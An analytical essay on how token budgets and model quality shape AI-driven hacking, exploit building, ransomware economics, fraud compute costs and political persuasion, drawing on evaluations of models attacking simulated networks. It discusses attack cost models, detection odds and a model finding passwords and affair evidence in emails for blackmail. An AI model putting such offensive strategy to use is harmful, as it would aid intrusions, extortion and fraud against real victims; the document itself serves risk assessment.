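Testers usually cap the number of tokens a model may use, partly because older models that hadn't succeeded early rarely succeeded at all. For *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI raised its cap to 50 million tokens on a set of private hacking tasks. A tool condensed the record of earlier work so that each model could continue beyond the amount of text it can take in at once. Irregular ran a parallel experiment on its own tasks, allowing up to 1,000 rounds.

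The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's illustration, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points for each of the 4.6 doublings. For about 8% of the tasks, the models succeeded only after the budget went from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An average run at the higher limit cost around $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60.

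Older models gained much less from the larger budget. They tended to lose track of what they had tried or fail to recover from a mistake, and more tokens only prolonged the failure. The models that made good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget appeared around November 2025. AISI warns that its samples were too small to establish exact success rates, and that results from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, suggest the pattern may not hold for all programming tasks.

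Random fuzzing also yields new flaws in proportion to the logarithm of compute, and extra machines were nearly useless there because Google already ran so many. It would have needed another 25,000 to double its fuzzing effort. Logarithmic returns are quite good for an attacker who has spent little so far, because the first doublings are cheap. If an attempt costs $10, doubling its budget takes another $10, and even ten doublings would bring the cost to only about $10,000.

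### A 32-step attack

Real intrusions require many steps in a row. AISI's simulated company network "The Last Ones", on which the previous section compared Kimi K3 with American models, has about 20 machines. According to *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* (Crosley, 2026), the model starts on an ordinary machine and has no passwords. It has to explore the network, steal passwords, move from machine to machine, break into the company's system for building software, and copy an internal database. AISI first estimated that an expert would need 14 hours to complete all 32 steps, then raised the estimate to 20 hours.

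*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million increased the number of completed attack steps by up to 59%, with no observed plateau, and required no particular skill from the person running the model. With the budget fixed at 10 million tokens, the average number of completed steps rose from 1.7 for OpenAI's GPT-4o to 9.8 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6.

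Opus 4.6 averaged 15.6 steps at 100 million tokens, according to Bowley (2026), in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*. Its successor in AISI's tests, Mythos Preview, averaged 22 steps with the same budget two months later, as AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports. These figures allow a direct comparison between more tokens and a better model:

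| Change | Average steps before | Average steps after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times the tokens for Opus 4.6 | 9.8 | 15.6 | 5.8 |
| GPT-4o to Opus 4.6, at 10 million tokens | 1.7 | 9.8 | 8.1 |
| Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, at 100 million tokens | 15.6 | 22 | 6.4 |

Two months of progress in models added slightly more steps than a tenfold increase in tokens. It also added more steps for the same money. Mythos Preview cost five times as much per token as Opus 4.6, and switching to it added six steps. At the rate in the first row, spending five times as much on Opus 4.6 would have added about four. This estimate assumes that Opus 4.6 would have kept improving beyond 100 million tokens, which nobody tested, and that the later steps are no harder than the earlier ones, though they probably are harder.

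There was no such choice with GPT-4o. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that GPT-4o's performance levelled off far below 10 million tokens, so no token budget would have taken it to step 10. Extra tokens greatly improve a good model's results but barely change a poor one's, so compute and model quality are complements here too.

Results also varied widely between runs. The best Opus 4.6 run reached step 22 and the worst stopped at step 11. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, in three of ten attempts, and it was still making progress when it reached the 100-million-token limit. AISI then tested a later checkpoint, a version of the model saved further on in its training. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed the attack in six of ten attempts. In three of ten attempts,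 it also completed "Cooling Tower", a seven-step attack on a simulated power plant that no model had finished before. By July, according to UK AISI and CAISI, four publicly released closed models and the open-weight Kimi K3 had completed "The Last Ones".

Some tasks have become too easy for extra tokens to matter. On the six longest of AISI's single tasks, each of which would take an expert eight hours or more, Mythos Preview succeeded every time with 2.5 million tokens. An attacker who needed only those skills would gain nothing from a larger token budget. Compute therefore matters most when a model can make progress on a task but can't finish it quickly.

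That range has changed quickly. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described the institute's hardest network so far, which has stronger security controls than "The Last Ones" and no route that its designers left open on purpose. Both of OpenAI's Astra models took over the network in every run they completed, while OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of compute. A setup mistake gave the model a head start, and AISI had switched off its safeguards. Even so, the difference between the two generations of models is so large that the token budget can explain little of it.

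### Cost per success

The price of a single successful run understates what an attack costs, because the attacker must also pay for the other runs. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers searched for unknown flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. They gave each copy of Mythos Preview the source code and a one-paragraph request to find a flaw, and told each to concentrate on a different file. Another copy then checked whether each report was real and important. One run found a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine reachable over the internet's standard connection protocol. That run cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find the flaw. The full search of a thousand runs cost just under $20,000 and also produced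 several dozen lesser findings.

Irregular proposed a measure that accounts for the failures. Cost per success is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If every run uses its full budget of b tokens, at a price c per token, and succeeds with probability p(b), then

cost per success = c × b / p(b)

In a hypothetical example, a model never succeeds with fewer than 5 million tokens, each doubling beyond that raises its success rate by 10 percentage points, and a million tokens cost $1.

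| Tokens per run | Cost per run | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | $5 | 0% | no successes |
| 10 million | $10 | 10% | $100 |
| 14 million | $14 | 15% | $94 |
| 40 million | $40 | 30% | $133 |
| 160 million | $160 | 50% | $320 |

An attacker who sets too small a budget per run pays for runs that stop before they can succeed, while too large a budget spends most of the extra money on runs that have already failed because the model made a fatal error, followed a dead end or met a problem it can't solve. The cost per success is lowest at a budget in between, which is always about 2.7 times the budget at which successes begin if the success rate rises with the logarithm of the budget. Real runs end as soon as they succeed, so large budgets are somewhat cheaper than the table shows, but AISI still found that the cost per success fell and then rose with the budget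 on its difficult tasks.

An attacker who cares about one particular target may still pay for long runs, since a 50% chance is better than 15% when there is only one opportunity. If any victim will do, the attacker is better off making many runs at the cheapest budget. The chance of breaking into one target grows only with the logarithm of the tokens spent on it, but the number of targets an attacker can try grows in direct proportion to total tokens. At $94 per success, doubling the spending from $9,400 to $18,800 raises the number of break-ins from 100 to 200. Compute is then the bottleneck until the attacker runs out of suitable targets or of people to make use of the break-ins.

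Anthropic's work on Windows shows how much it can cost to build attacks with a model. When a company publishes a security update, anyone can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw it repairs, then attack machines that haven't installed it. Specialists call such a known flaw an N-day. For *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave several models 21 updates to the core of Windows, without the source code. Mythos Preview built eight working exploits for $15,700, or about $2,000 each. Each exploit gave an ordinary user account full control of the machine. The model finished all eight before a typical managed fleet of Windows machines would have begun to receive the updates.

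Xiao and colleagues conclude that this kind of attack is now limited by the need for a few thousand dollars and API access. Their results show that access was harder to get than money. Most criminal groups could afford a budget of $15,700, but Mythos Preview was available only to organisations that Anthropic had chosen. Opus 4.8, which Anthropic sold to the public, had the same three attempts at each flaw and built no complete exploit.

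Cost estimates for a complete network attack have varied much more. The technology writer Drew Breunig calculated in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* that each Mythos Preview attempt at "The Last Ones" cost $12,500. Crosley at first repeated the figure, but later explained that it was wrong because Breunig had priced the whole budget of 100 million tokens at $125 per million, the rate for tokens the model writes. Most of the tokens in a run like this are tokens the model reads, which were listed at $25 per million.

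Even the lower price is too high. AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token run at about $85 for Opus 4.6, or 85 cents per million tokens, although Anthropic's list price was $5 per million read and $25 per million written. This is probably because a model rereads its earlier work at every step, and companies charge far less for text they have already processed. Multiplying $85 by five for the more expensive model gives about $425. Bowley allowed for extra tokens on the harder steps and estimated $880. Breunig's figure was therefore 14 to 29 times too high.

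Bowley's argument that AI was still a poor bargain for an attacker was fair in April but no longer holds. At $880 per attempt and three successes in ten, a completed attack cost about $2,900, while Bowley estimated that a human expert would cost $1,750 to $2,625. The later checkpoint succeeded six times in ten, which would halve the AI cost to about $1,500. Since then, according to Crosley, Anthropic has cut the price of its Mythos models by 60%. Bowley's estimate for the human expert also assumed 14 hours of work, and AISI's later figure of 20 hours would raise it to between $2,500 and $3,800.

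### Does the bigger budget win?

Breunig's price was wrong, but the argument doesn't depend on it, because cheaper tokens are cheaper for both attackers and defenders. AISI had found that the best models kept making progress for as long as it kept paying for tokens. If that continues, Breunig reasoned, a defender can make a system secure only by spending more tokens on finding its flaws than attackers will spend on exploiting them. Breunig wrote that "You don't get points for being clever" and compared the situation to cryptocurrency mining.

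Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the Redis database and writes as antirez, replied that mining is the wrong comparison. A miner who keeps guessing will eventually find a valid number, but a model that keeps searching the same code will run out of new lines of reasoning, and further runs will only repeat old ones. After that, he argued, the limit is the model's intelligence, and the side with the better model, or earlier access to it, will win.

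Sanfilippo's main example is the OpenBSD flaw, which combines three facts that are harmless separately. The code doesn't check where a certain range of numbers starts. Very large differences between those numbers wrap around, so the computer can treat one number as both smaller and larger than another. When that happens, the code deletes the only entry in a list and then tries to attach something to it, which crashes the machine. When Sanfilippo tried weaker models on this code, some reported the missing check or the wrap-around, because these resemble familiar mistakes, but could not explain how they combined. Somewhat stronger models made fewer such guesses and so reported nothing. Running either kind of model for longer would not have produced the exploit.

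Both positions fit the probability model for fuzzing, if pᵢ is now the chance that one run of a model finds flaw i. Breunig's view requires pᵢ to be small but above zero. If each run has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a flaw, a thousand runs have a 63% chance of finding it, and paying for more runs raises that chance. Sanfilippo's view is that pᵢ is exactly zero when weaker models look for the hardest flaws, so they would not find those flaws on any budget.

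Experiments that give two models the same number of attempts, or the same amount of time, favour Sanfilippo when the task is to build an exploit:

| Task | Limit | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits for Firefox flaws | several hundred attempts | Opus 4.6: 2 | Mythos Preview: 181 |
| ExploitGym, 898 known flaws | two hours each | Opus 4.6: 15 | Mythos Preview: 157 |
| Exploits from 21 Windows updates | three attempts each | Opus 4.8: 0 | Mythos Preview: 8 |

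The first row comes from Carlini and colleagues and the last from Xiao and colleagues. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports the ExploitGym results. A factor of ten or more at a fixed budget is far more than an attacker could expect from doubling the tokens a few times. A better model also needs less compute for the tasks it can do. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that, at the same price per token, Astra's successful attacks on real software cost substantially less than those of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also found several unknown flaws that Sol had missed. Most of the medium and hard challenges were still too difficult for both models.

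Breunig has a better case when the task is to find flaws. Epoch AI judged that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in building exploits, but could not tell how much better it was at finding flaws. Serious flaws reported by 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. In those months, Anthropic also offered selected companies up to $100 million in free use of the model to search their software. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for as many runs. The company AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had presented. This seems to conflict with Sanfilippo's tests, though recognising a flaw is easier than working out how to exploit it.

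Searching a program for flaws eventually turns up few new ones. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already used several AI tools on it before they tried Mythos Preview, which found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. This is encouraging for defenders because it suggests that a well-searched program has few flaws left for an attacker with a similar model to find, however much the attacker spends.

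On long attacks, whether more computing power helps depends on which model the attacker has. The best closed models were still gaining at 100 million tokens, which is consistent with Breunig's argument. The open-weight GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, as Sanfilippo would expect. DeepSeek's V4-Pro would be a good test of whether spending more can make up for a weaker model, because a full run costs only $1.19 and an attacker could buy 71 runs for the price of one with Opus. On tasks that V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both solved every time, V4-Pro cost 28 cents on average and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, so the cheaper model is a much better choice whenever it is good enough. V4-Pro never completed the 32-step attack in AISI's ten runs, but ten failures are compatible with a true success rate as high as 26%, so they don't show that all 71 runs would fail.

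This evidence supports a compromise that leans towards Sanfilippo. The model determines which attacks are possible, and the budget determines how many of them an attacker completes. A lead in models doesn't last long, though. According to Crosley, GLM-5.3, whose weights became available at the end of August 2026, produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on a public test where Mythos Preview produced 56. In one Anthropic experiment, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 turned the public details of a fix to the Chrome browser into a working attack for $20.40, with eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of a researcher's time. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that another downloadable model, available since November, matches a closed model from June on three better-protected networks. Once a good enough model is free to download, the remaining constraint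 is the budget, which is small for a single attack.

### When someone is watching

No defenders were active in any of these network tests, which flatters the value of extra compute.

Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and d the chance that a failed attempt alerts the defenders, who then shut the attacker out for good. With unlimited compute, the chance of ever succeeding is

p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

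If defenders never notice anything, d is zero and the attacker always gets in eventually. If they notice half of the failed attempts, an attacker whose model succeeds on 10% of attempts gets in at most 18% of the time, however many attempts they can afford. With a model that succeeds on 70% of attempts, the limit is 82%. When monitoring is good, attackers therefore need a better model rather than more money for attempts.

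The size of d in practice is uncertain. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said in March 2026 that current models' attacks tended to be fairly easy to detect, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which tested models against simulated defences, also found that the models left warning signs and that their results varied greatly from run to run. Both findings predate the Astra models. AISI also had several frontier models attack a copy of its own research platform with the same detection systems. Crosley reports that a basic commercial alarm system flagged none of the activity, while a more advanced one picked up some of it. For a company with only the basic system, d would be close to zero.

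None of this protects against work that attackers do on their own machines. Anthropic's researchers found the OpenBSD flaw and built the Windows exploits on isolated copies of the software, where they could fail repeatedly without alerting anyone. An attacker can do the same and approach the victim only once the exploit works, so extra compute remains fully useful for finding flaws and building exploits.

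### Who gains when inference is expensive

*Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, counts growing inference costs among the reasons AI may help attackers more than defenders. An attacker needs to succeed only once, so if thorough searches for vulnerabilities are expensive, they can pay for just one, while defenders have to pay to search everything they own.

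If a company had 500 separate systems and searching each one properly cost $20,000, as much as the OpenBSD project did, the company would have to spend $10 million to search them all. An attacker who picked a single system would spend $20,000. If inference became a hundred times cheaper, the company would spend $100,000 and the attacker $200. The ratio would still be 500 to one, but the company could easily afford to search everything. At the higher price, it would probably leave most of its systems unsearched, and the attacker could search one of those.

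Expensive inference also shuts out attackers with little money, such as a teenager who can find $200 but not $20,000. Ord saw this as a benefit. High costs therefore mainly favour well-funded attackers, such as governments and successful criminal groups, over small-time criminals and the defenders of large networks. When inference is cheap, everyone can afford it, and the outcome depends more on what each side can do besides buying tokens.

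Defenders have ways to reduce the imbalance. Thousands of companies use the same open-source programs, so searching a program thoroughly once and repairing the flaws protects all of them. Breunig expects this to make widely used libraries safer than code that a single company maintains, although an attacker also gains more from breaking a popular library. Defenders can also get the best models earlier. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview months before anyone could download a comparable model, and says they found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software.

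At current prices, tokens are a minor expense for a defender. In the exercise on its own platform, AISI found and fixed a previously unknown flaw that would have let an intruder impersonate other users. Crosley reports that the whole project used less than £1,000 of tokens, and that one model found a five-step attack for under £150. AISI's most experienced engineers had to separate the important reports from the rest, and their time was scarcer than tokens. An attacker can skip most of that work, because running an exploit shows whether it works. A defender has to confirm each flaw, write a repair that breaks nothing else and get people to install it. When Carlini and colleagues announced thousands of serious flaws in April 2026, the software's maintainers had fully repaired fewer than 1% of the potential flaws that Mythos Preview had found.

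## From capability to loss in cybercrime, fraud and political persuasion

A working exploit does no damage until someone uses it on a victim, finds something valuable and gets paid for it. Fraud likewise depends on a victim sending money, and propaganda on a reader changing their mind. A bottleneck at any of these later steps would limit the harm, however easy the earlier ones became.

### Twice as many flaws

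AI has already made the search for software flaws far more productive. Security organisations give each publicly reported flaw an identifier, called a CVE number. The security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 new CVEs between January and 13 November 2026, as Cornelißen reports in *100.000 CVEs* (2026), while the tracking site CVE.ICU counted 48,150 for the whole of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the increase to people searching for flaws with AI. The company says the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%.

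A truly constant share of flaws being exploited would be bad news. If the total number of flaws doubled, the number exploited would double too, which would mean attackers were using the new flaws as readily as the old ones.

*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the share of recorded flaws (CVEs) known to be exploited fell from 2.7% in the second half of 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026. In the latter period, VulnCheck found the first evidence of attacks on 495 flaws, 10% more than in the previous six months, while the number of CVEs grew by 45%. On these figures, a 1% rise in recorded flaws went with a rise of only about a quarter of a percent in exploited ones. Attackers began exploiting roughly 200 flaws within a month of publication, almost the same number as in 2024 and 2025.

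VulnCheck's November figure of 1.4% is the same as its figure for the first half of the year, so the company may have carried it forward. If it was still right in mid-November, attackers had exploited about 1,400 flaws in 2026, 59% more than the 884 that VulnCheck (2026) added to its catalogue in all of 2025. At the pace of the first half, the total would be about 870, or less than 0.9% of recorded flaws.

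Google's figures are less comforting. Its researchers found an average of 18 newly exploited flaws a month from January to August 2026, up from 10.5 a month in 2025, according to *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026). That is a rise of 71%, whereas VulnCheck's much broader count rose by 12% between 2025 and the first half of 2026. Zero Day Clock, a site that tracks disclosures and attacks, lists 57,883 CVEs for January to August 2026, a monthly rate about 80% higher than in 2025. On Google's count, exploitation has grown almost as fast as discovery.

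Zero Day Clock advises against dividing the number of exploited flaws by the number recorded. More organisations may now issue CVE numbers, which raises the number of recorded flaws even if nobody finds more. Attacks also tend to come months or years after disclosure, so some of this year's flaws will be added to the exploited list later.

Lists of exploited flaws also miss some attacks. In November 2026, researchers published more than 100 CVEs for OpenEMR, a free program that medical practices use for patient records. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that attackers were using five of the flaws against VulnCheck's decoy servers within 24 hours. Over 23 days, the servers recorded more than 1,000 attacks from 12 internet addresses. None of the flaws appeared in the US government's catalogue. But the attackers used only six of the new flaws, plus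 two older ones. *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026) finds that attackers more generally concentrate on a small, high-impact group of flaws.

These figures don't measure damage, since a single flaw can let attackers into one company or a hundred thousand. Attackers could also do more harm by using the same number of flaws sooner, before owners install the fix. Garrity finds that the median time from a flaw's publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. The supply of flaws probably still limits some attacks, but on the broader count attackers have not used most of the extra flaws.

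### Which step limits an attack

The Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* offers an explanation for the unused flaws. Every attack is a chain of steps, and a step is "rate-limiting" if doing more of it brings sharply smaller returns. To break into a company by email, for example, an attacker has to find suitable employees, write to them, steal a password, use it to get further into the company's systems, and launder the proceeds. If AI writes the emails, the attacker soon runs out of employees whose jobs and interests are easy to look up.

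The same reasoning gives a limit on what automation can achieve. If AI takes over a share f of the work in a crime and the rest takes as long as before, the same people can commit at most

1 / (1 − f)

times as many crimes. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. Suppose a theft takes 100 hours of work and AI removes the 60 technical ones. The group can then commit two and a half times as many thefts, even if its computing power is unlimited. The gains come late, though. Going from 90% automated to 95% doubles the output again, which is why the Golden Gate Institute expects a large impact once AI can handle all the rate-limiting steps of an attack together.

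Some limits have nothing to do with labour, and more chips would not ease them. One member of the institute's expert panel said that ransomware groups all rush to use a cheap new exploit and within a couple of weeks have "used up" the vulnerable victims. Other groups hold back because they fear the police, and one ransomware gang apologised after a partner attacked a children's hospital. Another panellist said that state hackers are mostly held back by a lack of intelligence about their targets rather than a lack of technical means.

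These are practitioners' opinions, unsupported by measurements, and the institute names important exceptions. AI could give advanced skills to people who don't fear retaliation. It could also improve attacks, letting an attacker break into more places without attracting more attention.

### A ransomware attack in numbers

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to put numbers on such chains. They modelled nine kinds of attack, and nine security experts worked through one of them in detail. In it, a gang of about ten people with $1 million encrypts the files of companies with 75 to 250 employees and demands a ransom. The gang is an affiliate, meaning that it uses ransomware supplied by a larger criminal operator. Without AI, the model gives each step roughly these chances, assuming the previous step worked:

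| Step | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Getting into the network | 60% |
| Running the attacker's code | 50% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% |
| Spreading to other machines | 65% |
| Encrypting the files | 80% |
| Getting paid | 30% |

These multiply to about 3.3%, or one paid ransom in 30 attempts. If AI guaranteed success at every step except the last, the figure would rise about ninefold, to 30%.

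The study also claims that network design caps success, but this claim comes from a separate exercise in which a language model played five security specialists. All five simulated specialists treated network segmentation, the division of a company's network into separate zones, as a barrier that no AI could overcome. The human experts were split on how much AI would help an attacker spread, and in their discussion of recovery costs some argued that most small companies do little segmentation. OpenAI's Astra models have since taken over a simulated network with strong security controls, which also counts against a fixed barrier. Even if segmentation held the fourth step at 65%, perfecting the other technical steps would raise the overall chance of success to 19.5%, six times the starting figure.

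The human experts put more weight on how the criminal business works. A newcomer has to be accepted as an affiliate, and one operator, LockBit, asked for a deposit of one bitcoin. Victims also have to believe the threat, which favours well-known groups. The ransom depends largely on what the company can afford and on its policy about paying. Despite these obstacles, the human experts expected AI to increase total losses far more than the simulated experts did, in some estimates by over ten times as much. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and their "state of the art" model dated from autumn 2025.

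Compute is a small part of this gang's costs. At the model's assumed average ransom of about $100,000, each attempt is worth around $3,300 before expenses. Astra's fastest successful network attack used about $50 of compute. If the gang could get an AI model that good, doubling the price of chips would hardly change its plans.

Police action seems to have mattered much more. LockBit's victims in the United States paid an average of about $53,000 per attack between January 2020 and May 2023, according to figures that Murray and colleagues collected. Police disrupted the group in February 2024. Its affiliates' average payout was about $30,000 that year and $5,000 in 2025, while AI models kept improving. This is only one group, and its affiliates could move to a rival operator.

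### Novices with agents

A lack of skill used to keep most people out of serious hacking. RAND, an American research institute, gave novices and more technical users the best chatbots of August 2025 and eight hours to break into practice systems. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference, and almost nobody solved the harder challenges.

In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a program that lets Anthropic's models run commands by themselves. With the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, it solved each challenge in under an hour. The prompts contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and the researchers intervened only when a process got stuck. Solving all the challenges cost less than $20 in total.

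In about eight months, skill went from being the bottleneck on these tasks to being nearly irrelevant, and extra compute played little part in the change. The 2025 participants could have asked their chatbots many more questions for less than $20. But they didn't understand the chatbots' explanations, and they lacked a model that could carry out the attack for them.

The comparison has gaps. RAND's staff operated the agents, so no novice took part in the second test, and the practice systems had no defenders watching them. A novice who gets into a real company also has to decide what to steal and find a way to sell it. But Sperisen and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume that unskilled people can exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now". If so, the number of attackers could grow even if established gangs stay as busy as before.

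### When small victims are worth attacking

The limits so far assume that criminals go on choosing victims as they do now. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, argue that AI will change that choice. They start from a simple formula:

value = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit

Attackers have to pay for an exploit before it earns anything, so they look for flaws in programs with millions of users. A program with 10,000 users may be much easier to break into than one with 10 million, but it isn't a thousand times easier. Suppose an exploit costs $20,000 in skilled labour and earns $1 per user. Programs with fewer than 20,000 users are then safe because attacking them would lose money. If a model can build the exploit for $500, only programs with fewer than 500 users are safe.

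Small programs seem to be attracting more attacks. Garrity reports that a third of the flaws newly exploited in the first half of 2026 were in software that runs websites, a larger share than in the past, and that many of these were in WordPress add-ons. That fits the prediction, but security companies have also been assigning far more CVE numbers to such add-ons, so part of the growth may come from better record-keeping.

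AI also changes what criminals can do after a break-in. A gang that infects thousands of home computers usually encrypts the files on all of them and demands the same sort of ransom from each victim, because nobody has time to read every victim's email. A language model can read it all. Carlini and colleagues tested this on half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001. A language model found over 600 passwords, with fewer than 5% of its reports wrong, while a conventional scanning tool found just over 300, with almost a third wrong. Without human help, a model also found evidence that an executive was having an affair with a colleague, which a blackmailer could use.

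Compute is a real cost here. The conventional tool processed the whole collection for $1.50, while the cheapest suitable models cost $60 to $100, or 40 to 67 cents per employee. That is too much for a criminal who expects a few cents from the average mailbox, and Carlini and colleagues say that some of their attacks were still too expensive to use widely in 2025. Cheaper inference would therefore lead directly to more victims, and prices have fallen quickly. At the 13-fold yearly decline Roodman measured, the $60 job would cost less than $5 a year later.

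Tailored blackmail also makes it easier to profit from a limited number of payments, since each victim may pay more to keep a secret than to recover files that are already backed up. Attacking many small victims makes this harder. Collecting $100 from each of a thousand people takes far more persuasion and instruction than collecting $100,000 from one company, and somebody has to turn a thousand payments into usable money.

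### Fraud on ten old chips

Most fraud needs no exploit at all, only convincing text, images or speech. Puri, a researcher at RAND, estimated the computing power for this by reconstructing four kinds of campaign as if a small open-weight model had produced all the material:

| Campaign | Based on | Material needed | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent emails to employees | Theft of over $46 million from Ubiquiti, 2015 | 2,500–25,000 messages | 15–30 days |
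| Social media botnet | 13,000 accounts that posted about Brexit | 50,000–100,000 posts | 15–30 days |
| Fake nude images for extortion | The DeepNude app, 2019 | 75,000–150,000 images | 50–100 days |
| Phone calls in a cloned voice | Scams on relatives of the person cloned | One spoken reply | 1–2 seconds |

Puri measured how much computation each kind of output takes on a V100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2017. Puri then ran random simulations that varied the number of messages, their length and the size of the model, and raised the upper estimates tenfold to allow for work such as researching the victims. Ten V100s would still provide more computation than the upper estimate for any of the campaigns, and they cost a few thousand dollars second-hand on eBay.

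Generating the botnet's posts with a hosted model would also cost little. The largest version writes 100,000 posts of 100 tokens each, or 10 million tokens. At $0.54 per million tokens, the November 2026 price of an open-weight model from OpenAI, they would cost $5.40.

Small models have also been catching up with large ones. Puri compared the sizes of more than 5,000 open models with their average scores on six standard tests. The size needed to score 35%, a middling result given that the best model scored 52%, fell about tenfold in a year. Puri acknowledges that companies sometimes tune models to do well on such tests, which makes the trend look faster than it is. Experiments on people provide more direct evidence. Participants recognised fake faces and voices from small models only about 60% of the time, a little better than guessing.

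The simulations cover models with up to 30 billion weights, and Puri grants that nobody has fully shown that models of this size can carry out the campaigns. A larger gap is that the simulated email campaign starts with the attacker already in control of employees' email accounts and ends once the messages are written. The real thieves also needed bank accounts that could receive over $46 million. The result is good evidence that compute doesn't limit these crimes, but it doesn't show that they are easy to commit.

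Supporters of controls on computing power can argue that limits would at least keep such campaigns small. Puri replies that small campaigns can be enough, since the Brexit botnet posted only about 65,000 messages and is "thought to have influenced a major geopolitical event". This example is weak because Puri cites no measurement of how many votes the posts changed. The argument is stronger for theft, where a few well-chosen emails to one company can bring in millions.

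Puri also concludes that if governments lowered their thresholds enough to catch these attacks, they would hit ordinary businesses first. Predicting the structures of 559 proteins takes 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ operations, and training a system that recommends products takes 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹. The botnet takes between 10¹⁶ and 6 × 10¹⁷, by the rule of two FLOP per weight per token. Transcribing a day of calls at a small call centre and screening a company's email are each estimated to take less than 10¹⁵, so Puri overstates the case in saying that every business task examined needs more compute than every attack. The practical conclusion still holds, because any limit strict enough to stop the botnet would also stop a biology laboratory.

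### Getting the money out

Before AI, two studies looked for the scarcest step in online crime, and both found it in the banking system. Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011), in *Click Trajectories*, followed spam from the email to the sale. They gathered nearly a billion web addresses from spam over three months, traced the servers behind the shops, and placed more than a hundred orders for medicines, counterfeit goods and pirated software to learn who processed the payments. Three banks handled the payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study.

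The researchers compared how much time and money a spammer would need to replace each part of the operation. Registering a new domain name takes minutes and a few dollars, but arranging a new bank takes days or weeks, and few banks would accept such customers. Closing spammers' bank accounts would therefore have hurt the trade much more than blocking their websites, and extra computing power would not have helped them recover.

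Florêncio and Herley (2012) make a similar argument about stolen bank passwords in *Is Everything We Know About Password Stealing Wrong?*. A bank can usually reverse a fraudulent transfer once the customer complains. To keep the money, a thief needs a money mule, who receives the transfer in their own account and immediately sends the money on in a form that nobody can recall. When the bank reverses the transfer, the mule is left with the debt. Mules are hard to recruit and soon lose their accounts, while stolen passwords are plentiful, which explains why passwords sell for a small fraction of the balances they unlock. A thief with 1,000 passwords but only enough mules for 30 transfers gains nothing by stealing more passwords.

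The invented fraud group met the same limit when it ran out of bank accounts. Cryptocurrency has since weakened that limit. Ransomware victims can pay without a money mule, as can investment scam victims who buy cryptocurrency themselves and send it to the thief. These crimes depend on persuading someone to make an irreversible payment, sometimes over weeks of conversation, and language models make that persuasion cheap. The thief must still convert the proceeds into ordinary money, usually through an exchange that checks identities, but criminals can buy accounts that have already passed those checks. For most fraud, ways to cash out are probably still scarcer than compute, though by less than in 2012.

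### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Political persuasion succeeds when people change their opinions, and the persuader does not need to collect any money. Researchers can measure the change by surveying people before and after a conversation.

Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, ran the largest such test, with almost 77,000 participants, 19 language models and 707 political issues. They varied the size of the model, its later training and its instructions separately, so the results show what each contributed:

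| Change | Effect on persuasion |
|---|---|
| Ten times the training compute | About 1.6 percentage points more |
| Later training aimed at persuasion | Up to 51% more |
| Better instructions in the prompt | Up to 27% more |
| Arguments tailored to the individual | Less than 1 percentage point more |

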